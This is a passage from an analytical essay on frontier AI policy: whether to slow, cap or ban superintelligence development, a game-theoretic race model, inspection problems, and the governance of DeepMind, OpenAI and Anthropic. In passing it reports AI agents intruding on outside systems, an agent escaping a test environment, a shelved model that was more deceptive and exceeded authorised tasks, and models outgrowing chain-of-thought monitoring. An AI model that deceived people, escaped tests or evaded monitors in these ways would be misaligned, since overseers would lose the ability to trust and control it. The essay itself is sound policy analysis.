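They can also point to medicine, where the best evidence so far comes from specialised systems. This may be their strongest reply, because the case for taking a large risk on AGI depends mainly on the prospect of longer lives. But AlphaFold's benefit to patients is still mostly a forecast. Hassabis told Abram that some drugs developed with its help were in trials and that he hoped to see dozens within a few years.

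Another reply is that general models have done more because companies have spent far more on them. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, according to Aguirre, so nobody knows what specialised tools would achieve with similar resources. But companies have a reason to spend more on a general model, which is easier to pay for because it can serve lawyers, programmers and chemists.

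### Tools that become agents

A short program can turn a model that answers questions into an agent. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that competition pushes developers in this direction. He reasoned that an agent earns more than a tool that has to wait for a person to approve each step, and that it can become more capable by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run.

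Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition of autonomy therefore includes systems that people could easily convert. That may leave few useful systems permitted, because if a short program can make the capable question-answering system he wants to keep autonomous, it already counts as autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or designing them to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make them less useful for research, which involves a lot of planning.

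A Scientist AI has the same weakness, since somebody could ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action. But a person would have chosen that goal, whereas Bengio mainly fears a system that acquires goals nobody chose and hides them. A predictor without goals would remove that danger, even if people could still misuse it. Having it refuse requests for plans might prevent some misuse, provided the developer kept the weights secret.

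Narrow tools are much harder to turn into dangerous agents. A program that ran AlphaFold over and over would only predict more protein structures. But people can still misuse narrow tools. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Some narrow tools would therefore need controls too, although a person would still have to make and use any poison they designed.

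## Should the frontier be slowed, capped or closed?

If a short program can turn a useful tool into an agent, choosing which kinds of AI to build won't reliably stop people from making the dangerous kinds. The alternative is to restrict the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to advance more slowly. OpenAI's leaders want them to stop at agreed levels of capability until safeguards catch up. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it.

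The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to slow, cap or close the frontier "capability restraint". He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He says safe development also needs progress in safety research and a way to evaluate risk. Restraint only postpones the danger if safety research doesn't progress, and nobody can know when to relax restraint without a way to evaluate risk.

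### Slowing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on September 12, 2026, after AI agents from several laboratories had got into outside organisations' systems. Amodei thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. He warned that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

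He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants capabilities to improve slowly enough for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
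2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei would use the extra time for safety research, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and compares studying those early models for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how quickly safety research can advance, which also determined the best length of delay in Bostrom's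 calculations.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would make much of this compulsory. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

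Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with much of the proposed law but not with the optimism behind it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice can make the risks very small. He also thinks a company that races to the front to set a good example makes everyone else race too. Amodei concedes part of this. He says leading gives Anthropic's example more influence but also accelerates the field.

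### Capping

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year and creating an international inspector modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman instead called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, however fast it advances. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

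The first threshold, which may not be far off, would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning. He doubts that any laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

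The November proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had earlier named auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers of mandatory safety standards.

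A cap also needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they show it text it has never seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

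log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, which researchers also call the log-perplexity. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability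 that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range Pachocki describes.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But a perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model will have, so a government that set a limit at 0.70 would not know what it was permitting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

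Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks, which 凤凰网 describes in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored 137 against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models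 became far more capable in that time.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse but the model doesn't. He fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are in effect practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

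These objections count against using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That combination would be harder for a company to cheat. But it brings back ability tests, and perplexity was attractive because those tests soon stop being useful.

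### Closing

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not cover other kinds of AI. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

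The condition about scientists is stricter than anything in Amodei's or OpenAI's proposals. Those would let a developer continue once it had satisfied evaluators or shown adequate safeguards, whereas the Statement requires most of a scientific field to agree. Estimates of the danger differ so widely that agreement could take decades. It might never come if only experiments on systems close to superintelligence could convince scientists, because a strict ban would rule out those experiments. The Statement also does not specify who would enforce the ban or declare its conditions met.

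People who expect disaster won't see a long wait as a flaw. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that methods resembling today's will give it the wrong goals, and that such a system would be lethal. If all four claims are true, delaying superintelligence helps only if somebody learns to control its goals in the meantime. The claim about wrong goals is the most disputed, and Amodei's whole plan assumes that careful developers can make it false.

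In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team turned the demand into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft limits the computing power used in training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that many. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but nobody could train a new one above the limit.

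Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit, so a hidden cluster below the threshold could do little harm with today's methods. Better methods would weaken this limit, as they would Aguirre's, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The team admits that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

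### If a less careful rival carries on

The usual objection to all three proposals is that developers who don't hold back will take the lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) applies this to a single company that stops. He argues that careful companies can afford expensive precautions only while they are ahead, so if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

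Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited pause. One company stops its capability research, defines the pause to suit its own organisation, and moves staff to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it resumes training, so it risks only a few months of its lead. OpenAI has shown that a company can stop for a while. According to Constantin, it said that after an agent escaped from a test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

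*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the objection as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

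Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as e × s is no more than Δ. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up:

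s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that to 40%, and doubling the lead has the same effect.

Extra teams usually make matters worse because they narrow the gap between the best two. With n teams, the gap averages μ/(n + 1).

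The effect of information is more surprising. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But the cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by δ whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(n × e), again capped at 1. For μ = 4 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

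| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |

Teams that know they are in a close race cut their precautions drastically. Knowing that a race is not close improves safety by a smaller amount, because a team with a large lead can at most be completely safe.

That is awkward for anyone who wants laboratories to be transparent. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores shows competitors where the company stands, and in this model that could increase the danger. But the model covers only what teams know about capability. It has no inspectors or agreements, so it can't include the benefit of knowing that a rival is being careful, which Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide. This suggests that companies should be open about their precautions but more guarded about how far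 ahead they are.

It also reveals a problem with caps. A leader that waits at a common limit lets everyone else catch up, so the gap Δ is close to zero when the limit rises, and the race restarts where the model predicts the least safety. OpenAI's condition that each developer must show adequate safeguards would have to prevent that, but in its proposal OpenAI doesn't say who would judge the safeguards.

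### The race with China

*Winning the Race*, the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, holds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more careful argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring decisive military superiority and doesn't want the Chinese government to have it. He adds that a comfortable American lead would allow time for safety work that a close race would not. This agrees with the race model, where safety rises with Δ.

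Amodei agrees with much of this. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow AI development at home while keeping export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries shouldn't race to build AGI, even out of self-interest. In their view, racing leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear conflict more likely. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, so the prize may be smaller than it looks. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much less risk.

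Two of these points are in tension. If AGI wouldn't let its owner dominate other countries, they would have less reason to go to war over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a government might still attack because it wrongly feared being dominated. Their case is weaker on cooperation. Amodei mentions American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than an agreement to stop building anything.

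In the race model, export controls probably increase the American lead, but they may also increase enmity, and the ratio of lead to enmity, s = Δ/e, rises only if the lead grows by a larger proportion. A lead over China also does nothing for safety if American companies use it to race one another, and the leading American developers are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. The threat from China is therefore a reason to want an agreement among American companies first, so that they can use the time they have. The threat is a much better argument against a permanent American halt than against slowing down by a few months.

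Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, both to secure computer systems and to respond to rogue agents built by others. He also says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument supports restricting who uses such models more than slowing everyone equally.

### What could inspectors check?

A rival's promise is worth little if nobody can check it. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023, OpenAI suggested tracking both. A near-total ban would be easier to verify, because any very large training run would break it. Under a speed limit or a cap, the same building might hold permitted and forbidden work, so an inspector would have to understand what the chips were doing.

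Perplexity is harder to compare than a count of chips because, as Mowshowitz points out, scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Inspectors could correct for differences in tokens by measuring the loss per character of text. They would still need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a shared set of test documents that no company had trained on. OpenAI's private source code can't serve as a test set for anyone else.

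The rate of progress is the hardest to verify, because much of it comes from ideas and experiments that leave no obvious physical trace. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed three indicators: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. A company could report all three, but outsiders would need inside access to check the figures.

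METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried a version of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Embedded evaluators can therefore tell the public whether they are worried, but readers have to take their reasons largely on trust. American companies might accept that from one another, especially now that they have promised the White House to develop common standards, but the Chinese government would hardly accept it from an American nonprofit working inside an American company.

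### Who pays for the delay?

If advanced AI would cure diseases, as Bostrom's calculations assumed, each year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented. Some people fear that a pause would also be hard to end. The LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on huge investment, and that investors scared off by a pause might not return. AI would then advance only as fast as computer chips improve. Like Bostrom, wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse for people now alive than a moderate risk of extinction.

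Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear of never restarting slightly crazy. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She seems right that a permanent stop is unlikely, given how much money a successful developer could make. But wolajacy's argument doesn't depend on a permanent stop, because many people who are now old or ill would die during a twenty-year slump in investment. Amodei's plan carries much less of this risk, since companies would keep training and selling better models.

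Amodei's plan is more open to the charge that it protects the leading companies. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure a smaller competitor.

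How much a restriction entrenches the leaders depends on its form. Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader, and a rule makes both advance at half their usual speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but the challenger now needs a year to reach the leader's current level, and the leader can sell the better product in the meantime. A cap on both companies has the opposite effect, because the leader must stop at the limit and the challenger reaches it six months later. A leading company therefore gives up more by supporting a cap than by supporting a speed limit, provided the cap is low enough to stop it and someone else decides when to raise it.

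## Can private companies be relied on to build AGI for public benefit?

Private companies would still build frontier AI under a speed limit or a cap, so either policy would depend partly on what those companies do when serving the public interest costs them money. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic saw this problem early and tried to commit their companies to a purpose beyond profit. DeepMind's founders didn't get the independence they wanted, and OpenAI's directors lost the first serious fight over their own independence. Anthropic's arrangement has not yet come under much strain.

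### Why careful people build it

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two had co-founded. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it calls its strategy a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, where they can study the models most likely to be dangerous and governments will listen to them.

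The companies add that only a business can pay to build AGI. OpenAI started as a charity and concluded within a few years that donations would never cover the computing. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion, well above the Gates Foundation's endowment.

The companies' argument is weak where it assumes that AGI is coming regardless, because they are helping to make that true. Altman wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build a safer alternative. Each group may have been right that the others would carry on without it, but together they increased the number of leading laboratories from one to three. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams usually reduces safety. The argument is a better reason for Anthropic to continue than it was to start, since OpenAI, Google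 and the Chinese developers would be unlikely to stop now if Anthropic did.

### DeepMind's promises

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. The founders obtained promises that nobody would use their technology for military or intelligence work and that an ethics board would oversee it. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that a contract gave this board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. But the companies never published the contract or named the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board still has that control.

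DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to create. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google was paying for DeepMind's research and had little reason to give up control of the results.

The military promise has not held up either. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. He may be right, but a promise between a company and its own subsidiary lasts only as long as one of them wants to enforce it, and the public has no standing to object if they abandon it.

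Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns DeepMind and decides who runs it. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the Gemini models, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Hassabis wrote that the change would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and on curing disease at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026).

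The man who negotiated the 2014 promises no longer manages the people building the models, and his successor has no separate chief executive's title. Nolan describes the change as formalising a shift that had already happened, so it isn't evidence that Google pushed him out. But it came when the next flagship Gemini model was months late and senior researchers were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic.

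Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure at the same time, after 27 years at the company. He is co-founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. However, Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing.

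### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit in December 2015 so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified, and it has never announced that one did.

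In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get up to $1 billion, and OpenAI's non-profit would keep anything beyond that. Because few investments return a hundredfold, the cap mattered mainly if AGI produced the enormous wealth that OpenAI expected, in which case most of it would have gone to the non-profit.

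The directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled its subsidiary and could dismiss the subsidiary's chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, 2023, they did, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

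The directors had the legal power they thought they had, and no court overruled them and no investor outvoted them. But if they had insisted on using that power, they might have been left running a company without staff.

Gioino describes a paper in which Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was what the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors undermined their own goal in a similar way, because Altman kept his job while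 the directors and many researchers most concerned about safety left.

Two companies are very little evidence for a general rule, and it isn't clear that the OpenAI case was about safety. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the chief executive's dismissal found that a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, led to it. If so, the crisis tested whether the directors could remove a popular leader. Stopping a profitable model might have been easier, since staff could have kept their chief executive, but it would also have threatened the value of their shares.

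Outside officials had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Under the version OpenAI completed in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. The restructuring replaced the profit cap with a stake for the Foundation of about 26% of the shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

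Whether the public gained from OpenAI's restructuring depends on how valuable the company becomes. If it merely does very well, the nonprofit's 26% stake is worth more than its old claim to profits above the cap on investor returns, because investors might never have reached that cap. If AGI produces returns of many hundreds of times the original investment, the stake is worth far less than the old claim.

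Fried doubts that the new directors are any more constrained than the old ones were. He told Gioino that Altman chose the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the business it is supposed to oversee. He worries less about the revised mission statement, which no longer contains the word "safely", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. However, if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement.

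OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose. Other people can't sue to enforce that purpose, even if they think OpenAI is endangering the public.

Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He also had a commercial interest in winning, because he had founded a rival, xAI. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but on May 18, 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. The verdict does not establish that OpenAI's new structure will protect anyone. It leaves the two attorneys general as the only outsiders who have shown they can change OpenAI's plans.

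### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed its governance structure deliberately, whereas OpenAI's grew out of repeated attempts to raise money for what began as a charity. Anthropic's founders created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors. They now have the right to elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

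The listing added a second centre of control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
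| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects most directors | No |

The founders can therefore outvote every other stockholder, even after giving away nearly all their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, public investors generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a warning from Anthropic that Lichtenberg quotes.

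The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on who can overrule it. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. Fried thinks the stockholders' power to do this is the arrangement's best feature, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid the sort of fight that ruined the OpenAI directors' plans.

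They agree about how the rule works but disagree about what a trust is for. Fried wants trustees who can nudge a company without ruining it. Someone who fears a catastrophe wants trustees who can stop the company when stopping would cost investors a fortune, and those are the decisions investors would be most likely to overturn.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing. That protects the trust from outside investors, but it gives formal power to the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the staff sided with their chief executive. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's mission. But they also own shares, which would lose value in a long pause.

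So far, the trustees haven't made full use of their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in early October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats. But one of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him. Their directors held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust is meant to check Amodei, but it went months without the votes to do so, even though it could have secured a majority by filling the vacant seat.

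One of the five trustee seats was also empty when Anthropic filed to list. The other four were held by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That seems fair, though trustees can question a company that ignores its own safety tests without knowing how to train a model.

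The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, nor was a separate voting agreement that may limit which directors the trustees can choose. Anthropic asks the public to rely on the trust as a check, so it is hard to see a good reason for keeping the trust's rules private.

### What the money does

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The buyers can't vote the founders out, so the listing doesn't give them control over Claude. But they can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money and would hurt employees who own stock.

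Anthropic's spending plans are probably a greater pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the company's October filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reported that by early November the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments, even if it had no other costs.

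The plan therefore works only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which probably requires better models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to rivals without it. Amodei wants a legal speed limit to keep this process from running its full course. The two positions are consistent if the limit applies to everyone, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. But a company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers has a strong reason to argue for a loose limit. Anthropic has some room to be patient, though, because it held $131 billion before the listing.

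There is evidence that companies will give up revenue for safety. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Anthropic has restricted its most capable hacking model and fought the Pentagon over the military use of Claude.

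OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 was good but fairly easy. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so safety and profit largely favoured the same choice. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that the decision delayed it by weeks, not years. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that endangered people who had never used it. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have reversed its decision. The decision is a stronger reason to trust the people who made it in September 2026 than to trust whoever holds their jobs in ten years.

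### Who made the companies stewards?

Some critics think the problem begins before any of these legal arrangements, with the stories companies tell about AGI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", and argues that such essays help create the companies' authority, which then appears to be a given.

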